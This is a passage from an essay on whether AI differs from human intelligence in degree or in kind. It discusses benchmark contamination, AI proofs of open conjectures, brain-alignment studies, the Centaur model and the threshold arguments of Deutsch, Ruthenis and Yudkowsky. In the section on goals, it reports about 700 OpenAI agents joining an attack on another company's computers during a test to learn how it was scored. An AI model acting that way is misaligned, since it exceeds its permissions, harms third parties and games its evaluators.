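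A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, uses code that was not publicly available. Leading models scored about 23 percent on it at its release, while comparable models scored above 70 percent on the older benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the new tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap. Their clearest evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. When researchers hid some of the wrong options, certain commercial models could guess the missing text. Unlike a right answer, the exact wording of a wrong one is hardly something a model could work out by reasoning, so these models had probably seen the test.

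Landgrebe and Smith conclude that contamination can rarely be ruled out, which is fair for public tests. But their conclusion does not apply to proofs of previously unproved statements, and AI produced several of these in late 2026. OpenAI (October 2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles in every dimension the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

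In November mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On December 2 Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) described in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* The problem is about bounded linear operators, which are rules that move the points of an infinite-dimensional space. The question is whether every such rule has some smaller part of the space, other than the zero point alone, whose points all stay inside it. An internal Anthropic model showed that the answer is no by constructing a rule with no such part.

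There was no answer key that could have leaked. Computer proof checkers also accepted the local smoothing and invariant subspace proofs. A proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so fluent writing cannot hide a faulty step. People still have to confirm that the statement in the checker's language matches the original problem, but this takes much less work than judging the proof.

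These results matter for the claim that AI only recombines what it has read. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors made a version of that claim before the late-2026 proofs appeared, when AI had already solved some of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they attributed those solutions to fast searching and recombining of existing techniques, and noted that some Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure. Obscurity cannot explain why the Riemann hypothesis stayed open, since generations of mathematicians had tried to prove it.

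If the claim means that an LLM can only repeat what is in its training text, the new proofs refute it. If it means that AI builds new results out of known methods, it may well be true, but most human mathematics is built the same way. To show that this separates people from machines, a critic would have to name something that recombination cannot produce. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, similarly asks skeptics to say in advance which test result would change their minds, and to accept the same result as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.

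Some philosophers put the claim in terms of interpolation, or filling in between known examples, as opposed to extrapolating beyond them. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* replied that the distinction loses its meaning when examples have many features. Suppose each feature of a new problem has a 98 percent chance of falling within the range seen in training, independently of the others. If the problem has 1,000 features, the chance that all of them fall within range is about two in a billion, so by that measure almost everything an LLM does with new text is extrapolation.

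The proofs show what AI can do at its best, in a field where a computer can check every attempt, but not how often the same systems fail or whether they reason as mathematicians do. Researchers have tried to answer that last question by comparing LLMs directly with brains.

### Predicting brain activity from language models

*Linguistics and human brain* describes the usual method for comparing LLMs with the brain. A person reads sentences in a brain scanner, and researchers run the same sentences through an LLM. Each layer of the LLM represents a word as a long list of numbers. The researchers fit an equation that predicts the brain signal from these numbers, then test it on sentences they held back. The score is usually a correlation, *r*, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none.

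Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, recorded signals from electrodes on the brains of nine epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute podcast. For each of the 48 layers of the LLM GPT-2 XL, they looked for the moment, within two seconds before or after the start of a word, when that layer best predicted the brain signal. In Broca's area, a language region at the front of the brain, this moment came later for deeper layers. For words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly, the correlation between a layer's depth and this moment was 0.85. The correlation was above 0.9 in two other language regions, but a region near the hearing areas showed no clear order. Goldstein and colleagues infer that the brain goes through a sequence of steps over time similar to the one an LLM goes through from layer to layer.

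Critics doubt that such matches show shared computation. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues argued in March 2025 that apparent matches can come from fragile methods and overlooked confounds. For instance, brain signals change slowly, so anything else that changes slowly may seem to predict them.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, studied brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Language models predicted activity in similar regions in all three languages, but the choice of layer made little difference. Simple word lists, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence, often predicted activity about as well. Much of the match may therefore reflect what individual words mean rather than how a listener combines them. But the scanner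 took only one picture every two seconds, so the study could not test the fine timing that Goldstein and his co-authors measured.

A stricter analysis, Jia's *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026), found even less alignment. It required models to beat controls such as random numbers that drift as slowly as brain signals, or the model's own numbers shifted out of step with the words. Models beat a simple baseline in 196 of 414 prediction tests, but passed none once Jia added the harder controls. They also passed none of the 146 overall comparisons. The method could detect signals that Jia had planted, and it recognized repeated recordings in one dataset. But in another dataset, one person's brain did not pass as a match for another's, so an LLM's failure on that dataset is weak evidence that it works differently from a brain.

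In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) compared how word order affects the representation of sentences in human brains and language models. Thirty people read 108 sentences, including pairs such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". The researchers measured how similar the sentences were to one another in brain activity and in each model's representations. Among sentences that shared many words, the correlation between brain similarity and model similarity was −0.20 for a model that ignores word order, −0.05 for LLM-type networks, and 0.07 for a model that explicitly records who did what to whom.

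Two details weaken the conclusion that LLMs miss sentence structure. People's ratings of how similar the sentences were had almost no correlation with brain activity, even though those people understood the sentences. Also, the model that scored best used GPT-4 to label the role of each word. So an LLM can work out who did what to whom, even though the numerical summaries of sentences that the researchers took from such networks did not reflect this well.

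Similar representations can show that two systems carry some of the same information, but not that they use it in the same way. A mercury thermometer and a digital one give nearly identical readings but work on different principles. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) points out that a single layer may mix thousands of features of words, grammar, meaning and context, and any combination of these might produce the match. To show a shared mechanism, researchers would have to disturb corresponding parts of both systems and find that both fail in the same way.

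A poor match does not prove a difference in kind either, since two computers can run the same program and store its data differently. The models in these studies are also old or small (GPT-2 XL dates from 2019), so the results are weak evidence about the systems that proved theorems in 2026.

### Centaur and human choices

Psychologists have made a similar comparison with behavior. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) gathered more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote the experiments out as text and built a model called Centaur by training an LLM, Llama 3.1, to predict each choice.

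Centaur's average penalty, −ln *p*, was 0.44 for people whose data it had not been trained on, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. Centaur therefore typically gave about a 64 percent probability to the choice a person made, and the specialist models about 57 percent. Llama 3.1 scored 0.58 before the extra training, almost as well as the specialist models, so it had already learned a good deal from ordinary text about how people choose.

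Other researchers then tested whether Centaur behaves like a person outside the data it was trained on. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in some experiments with an order to pick a particular option. A person who understood the order would follow it, but Centaur mostly kept making the choices that people had made under the original instructions. It seems to have learned patterns in the answers partly independently of the tasks that produced them. So although Centaur predicts human choices well, it may not make decisions the way people do.

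*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared thinking effort in people and in LLMs that write out intermediate steps, using problems that require finding the best explanation. It takes the similarity as evidence of shared computational constraints, but not of equivalence. Some problems may need more steps no matter who or what solves them.

### Learning, bodies and goals

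People who believe in a difference in kind usually point to abilities that AI seems to lack, since evidence about brains and choices doesn't settle the matter. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) lists 23 requirements for general intelligence and argues that progress on one need not carry over to the others, so making models larger cannot meet them all. But he allows that current designs may satisfy some of them. Each apparent gap therefore has to be judged separately as one of kind or degree.

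People learn language from much less data than LLMs do. A child hears roughly 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion word fragments, over 100,000 times as many. Chen and his co-authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. This is a fair answer about how capable a system is once trained, but slow learning is a handicap where data are scarce.

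A trained LLM can also pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its instructions. In a test of research skill, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much experimental computing as the best of 24 human experts. But the model had already trained on far more text than any of the experts had read. So far, this gap in data is a very large difference in degree. Steven Byrnes disagrees and thinks LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm.

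Learning after training is closer to a difference in kind. A person's brain keeps changing with experience, but developers normally leave an LLM's weights fixed once people are using it. The model can still use what is in the current conversation. In the Daily Nous discussion, David Duffy compared this limitation to Korsakoff's syndrome, in which people have trouble forming new memories, and said that such deficits do not take away general intelligence. Software can save notes for later, but notes preserve facts better than skills. Someone who could remember violin lessons only through notes would struggle to learn to play. Machines can gain lasting skills from experience, since developers can train a model further on its past work, but a typical deployed model cannot do this on its own.

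The gap between AI and people on long independent projects is shrinking. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors wrote that LLMs struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, completed without help 46 percent of research jobs that would take a person two to four hours. That was in October, up from 23 percent in March. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) described a longer project. Dozens of agents under one researcher spent 11 days writing the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People still chose these projects and checked the results, but the difference looks like one of degree because the success rate on OpenAI's research jobs doubled in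 seven months.

Whether general intelligence requires a body depends partly on how it is defined. Chen and his co-authors point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and was no less intelligent for it. In the Daily Nous discussion, Daniel Story objected that their definition covered almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, some of which involve controlling a body. Critics also say that people learn things from living in the world that nobody writes down. A participant in the Leiter Reports debate noted that LLMs decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because they train on written opinions but not the unwritten reasons behind them.

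Another participant gave the example of a drawing of a possum in which the label "ear" pointed to a foot. Someone else answered that developers had added vision to the models late and could fix such errors. LLMs can already process images and sound, and engineers have connected them to robots, so this gap also looks like a difference of degree. A text-only model has no body, but that rules out general intelligence only if the definition includes physical skills, or if some intellectual skills cannot be learned from records of other people's experience.

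It is harder to say whether AI differs from humans in degree or in kind when it comes to choosing goals. Chen and his co-authors accept that LLMs don't set independent goals, but compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, replied that general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. AI agents can do this to some extent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) examined an incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on another company's computers during a test. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

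Nobody had given the AI systems that goal, but it served the larger aim of doing well, which came from their training and instructions. People also form new goals that serve drives they got from evolution and upbringing. Deutsch would still see a difference in kind, since he expects an AGI to be able to drop the task and take up something more interesting. Testing this would require a way to tell whether a new goal is independent or only a means to an old one, and there is no agreed way to do that.

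### Measures that assume a single scale

Several research groups now place AI on a graded scale of ability. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose one such scale for Google DeepMind in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would test an AI on each faculty with private problems it cannot have seen, and give the same problems to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The AI's score on a faculty would be the percentage of those adults it outperforms. A system could, for example, be at the 99th percentile in reasoning and the 20th in learning.

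Continuity is built into the framework's design. It extends an earlier company framework that treats intelligence as continuous, and Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system accomplishes, not how. Every system therefore gets a position on the human scale, whatever is happening inside it. An AI that scores zero for learning might be slightly worse than every adult in the sample, or it might lack the capacity altogether. The framework is useful for finding weaknesses, but its results cannot be used as evidence that AI differs from human thought only in degree.

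The tests also have to be varied, as the framework recommends, because a model that scores well on one format may do worse on another. Bakshi cites one study in which GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most tests of understanding what others believe and intend, and another in which such models did much worse when researchers reworded the questions.

Percentiles can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose human scores on a test follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and an AI scores 40, 70, 100 and 130 in four successive years. Its percentiles are about 0, 2, 50 and 98. The AI rises by only about 2 percentile points in the first year and about 48 in the second, although its score improves by 30 points in both.

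## The argument that general intelligence is all or nothing

Deutsch and Ruthenis argue that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, so a system without it that steadily improves is getting better at something else. On this view, a percentile for learning or reasoning makes no sense, because a system can't have part of a general intelligence. Both rely on the fact that adding one small part to a limited computer can enable it to compute anything computable.

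### How a machine becomes universal

A system is Turing-complete, or universal, if it can compute anything Turing's universal machine can, given enough memory and time. Ordinary programming languages have this property. Machines that fall just short of universality can be surprisingly weak.

A machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory cannot always tell whether a row of a's is as long as the row of b's that follows it. It can keep count only by changing state, so a machine with 100 states must have been in the same state for two different counts by the time it has read 100 a's, and it cannot tell those counts apart. Adding states raises the limit, but no finite number of states removes it.

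With a stack, the machine can check whether a row of a's matches a row of b's, however long the rows are. A stack is a memory that works like a pile of plates. The machine can put a symbol on top or take the top one off, but it cannot reach further down. It adds a symbol for every a and removes one for every b, and the rows match if the stack runs out exactly at the last b. But if a row of c's follows, the machine cannot check that all three rows match, because it emptied the stack while counting the b's.

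With a second stack, the machine can solve that problem and every other problem that any computer can solve. It can imitate a Turing machine by keeping the symbols to the left of the scanner on one stack and the symbols to the right on the other. To move along the tape, it takes the top symbol off one stack and puts it on the other. There are no further jumps after this one, because more stacks may save time but don't let the machine compute anything new.

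### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch describes similar jumps outside computing. The largest common Roman numeral is M, for a thousand, so writing two million takes two thousand M's or a new symbol. Ten digits can express every whole number under the rule that a digit's value depends on its place. Adding symbols to the Roman system raises the largest number that is convenient to write but never produces that rule.

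Deutsch thinks that people are also universal explainers, meaning that they can create an explanation of anything that has one. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he expected AGIs to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch's answer has one part about hardware and another about software.

The hardware part of the argument is the stronger of the two. A person with pencil and paper can work through the steps of a universal Turing machine, so a brain can compute at least as much as one, and no accepted model of computation can compute more. In *David Deutsch*, a 2025 podcast interview from the AI company Sana, Deutsch said that brains, chess engines and LLMs are all equal in this respect. The remaining limits are speed and memory, which people can overcome with better tools.

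If the hardware is equal, the difference between a mind and a chess engine must lie in the program. Deutsch argues that people, given enough time and memory, could grasp any explanation that a program could. If they couldn't, part of the world would be beyond explanation, and he considers believing in such a realm no better than believing in gods on Mount Olympus. On this view, an AI could leap to general intelligence, but it could not make a second leap to a kind of thought as far above ours as ours is above an insect's.

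His reason for expecting a single jump is more tentative. He infers it from one case, humans, and presents it as a guess. He writes in the book that creativity, consciousness and related attributes "all seem to have arrived in one jump to universality in humans". He knows of no argument that they can exist separately, so he assumes that they can't. Sana recorded him saying that he would be surprised if attributes that evolved together turned out to be independent.

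Deutsch concludes that better imitation is not progress toward AGI, because imitation improves by degrees and he thinks general intelligence arrives in a jump. He sees no reason to think a chatbot is closer to being a person because it can fool judges for longer.

Deutsch has a deeper objection to how people build AI. He says every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the search further to moves that serve a fixed goal. A thinker chooses its own goals, so he expects that developers will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. In *Creative blocks*, he says that what distinguishes human brains is "qualitatively different from all other functionalities" and that programmers cannot specify it in the usual way. His example is a program that must produce a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen matter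 that astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies. A programmer who listed the acceptable answers would already have made the discovery, so none of them would be new.

Deutsch's example does not fully support his objection, because a programmer can specify how to recognize a good answer without having one. In mathematics, for example, developers can reward a program whenever a proof checker accepts its work, and the program can then find proofs that nobody knew. Explanations in physics are harder to check, but a program could at least compare a theory's consequences with existing observations. Deutsch's objection still applies to the choice of problem, because the proof checker does not determine which theorems are worth proving.

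### Ruthenis's two requirements

Ruthenis proposes a mechanism, whereas Deutsch mostly offers a definition. Ruthenis argues that a generally capable system needs a way to model any situation, including one made of unfamiliar kinds of things, and a planner that can work out what to do from any such model without practicing first. The ability to model any situation requires Turing-completeness, and Ruthenis holds that this makes the planner all or nothing too.

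Ruthenis illustrates this with tic-tac-toe. Imagine that you lose all memory of the game, hear the rules again, and have an hour to think before you play a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects you to win easily, mainly by reasoning about the board rather than by playing thousands of practice games in your head. Of the eight winning lines, four pass through the center square, three through each corner and two through each side square. Anyone who notices this can tell that the center is a good opening move before playing a game. An animal that finds a new fruit, by contrast, has to taste it to learn whether it is good.

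On this account, neither part is much use without the other. A system that can model a new situation but has no planner able to use that model must still learn what to do by trial and error. A planner that gets no new models can plan only for situations the system can already model. Ruthenis therefore expects ability to rise steeply once a system has both.

He also argues that any general mind would have to work this way. The world is much larger than any mind in it, so a mind has to summarize, and the summaries follow different rules from the things they summarize. A ball does not behave like the particles in it, and the rules of a good story have little to do with grammar. A mind that might have to think at any of these levels of summary must be able to handle any kind of rule. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, he compares this with probability theory, where a few simple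 consistency requirements lead to one set of rules for reasoning under uncertainty.

The comparison supports part of his case by showing that there can be a single ideal way to reason. But people break the rules of probability all the time and still make useful judgments, some people more than others. Even if general intelligence had one correct form, systems could still approximate it to different degrees.

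### Stored skills and fresh reasoning

Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills already learned, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. Ruthenis thinks the LLMs of 2023 had an enormous amount of crystallized intelligence and no fluid intelligence.

Ruthenis gives the example of an LLM that reads that *vulpnftj* equals −1 and then correctly says that 3 + *vulpnftj* is 2. The model has almost certainly never seen that name before, so it has learned something. He suggests that it has a stored procedure for arithmetic, with blanks for a variable's name and value that it fills in. Above this procedure there may be a more general one for solving equations, and above that another for mathematical reasoning, each with its own blanks. Similar hierarchies would cover law, physics and literary style. These procedures can be combined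 in so many ways that the model can respond sensibly to nearly anything, but it adapts only by using procedures created in training and cannot add new ones by itself.

This is a hypothesis about what happens inside an LLM, and Ruthenis acknowledges that it is hard to test from outside, because a model that has learned a hundred board games may play the next one well just because it resembles two of the others. He also concedes that a large enough collection of stored procedures would amount to full generality, though he expects this to be an extremely inefficient way to get there. This concession allows for a gradual route to general intelligence, so his argument is about which route is more efficient.

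Even if training assembled the machinery for fresh reasoning, which Ruthenis calls the core, he allows that its effects might not show immediately. The delay could have several causes. The core might have little computing power, or the system might seldom use it, just as people often act without concentrating. Stored habits might override the core's conclusions, as instincts do in people, or the system might lack skill in directing it. For a time the AI would behave almost exactly like one with no core. In the comment thread *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, Ruthenis calls this stage "asymptomatic". He wants researchers to detect the core at this stage because he expects safety methods designed for earlier systems to fail once it takes over.

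He also argues that the delay might be very short. If LLMs do so much with stored skills alone, developers are already using far more computing power than a minimal general intelligence would need. The first core to form in such a system would have all that power available. Within a few steps of one training run, the system might go from having no general intelligence to having more than any person. He compares this to an extreme case of the sudden learning that researchers have seen in small networks.

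The possible delay makes the theory more plausible as an account of humans, but also harder to test. Gradual improvement in an AI could mean that its stored skills are growing or that a core has formed and is slowly taking effect, and an observer who sees only the results cannot tell which.

### How far the comparison with computers goes

Very simple systems can be Turing-complete. One example is Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. Each cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbors, so a table of eight lines specifies the whole rule. Any LLM that can run programs and save files has a Turing-complete machine at its disposal. General-purpose computers became Turing-complete decades ago, and almost all the progress in computing has come since then, from more memory, more speed and better programs.

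Deutsch and Ruthenis both think general intelligence needs more than universality. For Deutsch it also needs a program that creates explanations, and for Ruthenis a planner that can use any model. But the theorems about universality concern computation, so they do not show that explaining or planning is also all or nothing. A planner might handle many kinds of new model and fail with others. Even machines that fall short of universality differ in power, since a machine with one stack can do things that a machine with none cannot.

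Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI is a harder case for Ruthenis because it has both of his parts in full. It can model anything computable and plan with any of those models. AIXI considers every program that fits its observations and gives a program *L* bits long a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward across all these programs. This would take infinite computing power. There are about 10³⁰ programs of just 100 bits, which is roughly the length of a twelve-letter word. Joel Veness and colleagues built a workable approximation in 2011 that learned games such as tic-tac-toe and a simplified poker, but nothing like the leap Ruthenis describes followed.

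When a commenter raised AIXI under his post, Ruthenis replied that people can also derive good abstractions and rules of thumb for themselves, and that general intelligence is the procedure for doing this systematically. This reasonably describes what AIXI's approximations lack, but it shifts the discussion from whether a system could ever solve a problem given unlimited time, which has a yes-or-no answer, to how quickly it finds useful ideas, which is a matter of degree. If people are so capable because they find useful ideas quickly, the comparison with Turing-completeness gives no reason to expect a threshold in that ability.

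Another difficulty is that no finite machine is truly universal. A laptop with eight gigabytes of memory has a fixed number of states, about 2 to the power of 69 billion, and brains are finite too. Deutsch replies that people can add memory whenever they need it, starting with pencil and paper. This works for computation, but it is less clear that it works for understanding. Someone could follow written instructions for a vast calculation, get every step right, and have no idea what the result meant. Deutsch would answer that understanding means creating an explanation, which is more than following steps. But then being able to compute anything with enough pencil and paper does not show that people can explain everything. There might be things a person could not understand, however much paper they had, and they might never notice.

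Patel asked what could show that some problems are beyond us. Deutsch answered that his view is philosophical and that no experiment could refute it. He rejects the claim that a problem is insoluble unless someone explains why, because without an explanation people could say the same about any problem. That is a good reason not to give up on a problem, but it isn't evidence that human minds have no limits.

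### Differences between people and between animals

Patel asked Deutsch how general intelligence could be all or nothing when people differ so much. He cited a literacy survey in which 21 to 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, such differences lie in software, by which he means ideas, interests and culture. He compared the low scorers to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn.

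Patel answered that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, which is hard to explain by culture. Deutsch suggested that adults might respond to some unnoticed trait that twins share, and so treat them alike. This is possible, but the trait would need to have a large effect on how parents behave, and researchers have failed to find it. Ruthenis has a simpler reply, which is that people share the same basic procedure but differ in working memory and in the mental resources they can give to reasoning. Similarly, two computers can both be universal even if one is a million times faster.

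The simpler reply preserves the threshold but makes it a poor predictor of how capable a system will be, since two minds could both be fully general and still differ this widely in what they achieve. The system's effect on the world would depend on speed, memory and knowledge, all of which come in degrees.

Animal behavior raises the same issue. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. This looked to him like guessing and testing, and so like a limited form of creativity. Deutsch replied that genes can encode very sophisticated programs. A wolf chasing a rabbit weaves through a pattern of trees that no wolf has met before, and the skill that gets a cat onto a branch could also get it onto a handle. He added that a dog caught in a bush just shakes itself, because its genes didn't give it the idea of making matters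 worse for a moment to get free. This genetic explanation fits these cases, but it could be applied after the fact to almost any clever act by an animal. Deutsch also says that no animal can tell stories, which is a better example because observers can check whether animals lack that particular ability.

Commenters on Ruthenis's post asked him what the world would look like if no threshold existed. He said he would expect animals to vary more in what they can do, people to apply their knowledge less widely, and some parts of nature to seem permanently beyond our understanding. One commenter replied that nature did seem incomprehensible at first, and that people came to understand it through centuries of accumulated work. The present reach of human knowledge fits both accounts. People may always have had a universal capacity, or writing, mathematics and many generations of effort may have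 extended a limited one.

### When a smooth cause has an abrupt effect

Another reader suggested a middle position, in which general intelligence comes in degrees but its effects do not grow evenly. Suppose that each idea a mind has leads, on average, to *r* further ideas. One idea then produces *r* more, those produce *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

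| Further ideas per idea (*r*) | Total from one idea | Rounds until half have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 |

If *r* starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 a year, the total takes four years to go from 2 to 10. It reaches 100 less than eleven months later, and about a month after that, *r* reaches 1 and the total has no limit. Because *r* rises steadily throughout, someone plotting it could have predicted that date, even though the total breaks away from its past trend.

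The same formula describes reliability. If a reasoner gets each step right with probability *r*, it takes 1/(1 − *r*) steps on average to reach its first mistake. That is 10 steps at 90 percent accuracy and 100 at 99 percent. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore make long projects feasible.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing compared minds to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a pile sets off a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below critical size and keeps growing if it is above. Turing thought that most human minds are below critical size and produce less than one idea in reply to each idea they are given. He thought a smaller number are above it and may turn a single idea into a whole theory. He placed animals well below critical size and asked whether a machine could be made to exceed it. He considered the analogy suggestive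 but did not claim it was a convincing argument.

Turing's threshold divides humans into two groups, whereas Deutsch and Ruthenis put all healthy people on the same side of theirs. His is also a different kind of threshold, because a mind just above critical size has slightly more of the same thing as a mind just below it, but no additional part.

Crossing the line need not look dramatic either. After 50 rounds, a mind with an *r* of 0.99 has produced about 39 ideas and a mind with an *r* of 1.01 about 64. After 1,000 rounds, the totals are 100 and roughly two million. A threshold can go unnoticed for a long time if each round is slow, as it was when people passed on ideas by word of mouth, but in a fast machine the rounds might take seconds.

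Nobody has measured *r* for any mind, and a single value for each mind is surely too simple. The same AI might be above critical size in mathematics, where it can check each idea immediately, and below it in biology, where it has to wait for experiments. If it reached critical size in one subject after another, its general ability would rise in a series of uneven steps. Ideas within a subject may also become harder to find, which would lower *r* again.

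### What the record since 2023 does to the argument

In 2023 Ruthenis wrote that LLMs' ideas felt stale and that they had made no scientific breakthroughs. He took this as some evidence that they had no core of general intelligence. That evidence no longer holds, since AI has now proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

He could say that the newer systems have crossed the threshold. They differ from the models of 2023 because developers now train them heavily on problems with checkable answers and let them reason at length. But he expected a system with general intelligence to be "qualitatively more capable than any pre-AGI system", and AI had been getting better at mathematics for years before these proofs. If they have crossed it, the change was much less conspicuous than he predicted, unless the core is still weak and most of its effects are to come.

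He could instead say that the systems have not crossed the threshold and that they produced the proofs by combining stored procedures in new ways. The threshold would then matter far less than he thought. He had maintained that oracles and research assistants without general intelligence would produce no useful research, but they would be able to settle famous open problems.

The recent proofs challenge Deutsch's position less, because he cares about who chooses the problem. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his response to a test from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman imagined a future model that solves quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with gravity, and explains why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general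 intelligence. The recent proofs would not pass the test, since mathematicians had posed those conjectures long before. But if a system trained toward testable objectives did pass, Deutsch would have to accept it as an AGI and give up his claim that such training cannot produce one.

Neither a new proof nor a steady rise in benchmark scores is evidence against a threshold, because stored skills can also grow steadily and apply well beyond the problems they came from. A better test would use problems that people invent after a model's training ends, each less like anything it has seen than the last. The first might be chess with one rule changed, followed by a game with unfamiliar kinds of pieces, and finally a small new branch of mathematics. The model would get the rules and time to think, but no practice.

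If there is a threshold, a model below it should make progress up to some point and then fail, however long it thinks. A model above it should keep making progress in every subject when given more time, and few models should fall in between. Gradual improvement would count against a threshold. Each new generation of models would get a little further than the last, and extra thinking would always help somewhat, by different amounts in different subjects. One commenter on Ruthenis's post predicted this in 2023, expecting LLMs to show modest fluid intelligence that would grow continuously.

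Ruthenis rightly points out that nobody has a map of which problems are close to which, so it is hard to measure how far a new game is from familiar ones. A defender of the threshold could always say that the new game was an old one in disguise. Evidence from inside a network would be harder to dismiss. If researchers followed a model through training and found that its ability to handle new problems grew out of many separate parts, each useful before the others existed, there would be no single core whose completion could cause a jump.

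## What human evolution suggests about sudden jumps

Evolution has produced general intelligence at least once. People who expect a sudden leap in AI often point to how quickly this happened, comparing humans with chimpanzees.

1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees parted roughly six million years ago, which is recent by evolution's standards.
2. The brains of the two species differ only modestly in size and design.
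3. Their achievements differ enormously. People have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones.
4. So a small change in a mind can bring a huge change in its power.
5. Developers who improve AI step by step may pass the same point, and its power would then jump.

The first three premises are factual claims. The fourth follows only if the small change in the mind caused the large difference in achievement, and the fifth follows only if AI development resembles evolution in the relevant ways.

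### Yudkowsky on brain size

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument in detail in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's but doubts that size alone explains the difference in intelligence. Natural selection can enlarge an organ quickly, so if a larger ape brain were enough to make a human, humans would probably have appeared much sooner. He concludes that most of the difference in intelligence comes from the brain's algorithms.

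However, brains grew over human evolution as their algorithms improved. Yudkowsky infers that better thinking and larger brains must both have kept bringing enough benefit to justify the energy they used. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, which the body could otherwise use to fight disease. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy. If extra thinking brought little benefit, the brain should shrink and leave the spare energy for the rest of the body.

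This evidence shows the direction of the effect but very little about its size, as Yudkowsky concedes. It counts against the idea that each step up in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware, since our ancestors became human without a hundredfold increase in brain size.

He also sees no sign that brains became harder to improve. On his dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a small brain, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to reach modern humans. If each gain had been ten times as hard as the last, the second interval should have been much longer. He concedes that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, so the second interval may have included more evolutionary change than its length suggests.

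Yudkowsky therefore expects that engineers who could build an ape-level mind would find the rest easy. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures, and he compares human intelligence to icing on a cake. But AI has acquired some of the abilities that came last in evolution before many that came first. LLMs could write essays and computer programs before any robot could climb a tree as a young chimpanzee does. AI may therefore never go through an ape-level stage that is only a short step from human intelligence.

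### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has tested the premise that the two brains differ only modestly. Her laboratory breaks brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei and counts the nuclei in samples. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she reports that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, as expected for a primate brain of its size. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons as another is ten or eleven times as heavy, while a rodent brain with ten times as many is about 35 times as heavy. A rodent brain as heavy as ours would have only about 12 billion neurons.

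The table shows her figures and one for the macaque monkey from *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*. She predicted the numbers for apes and extinct species from their brain sizes.
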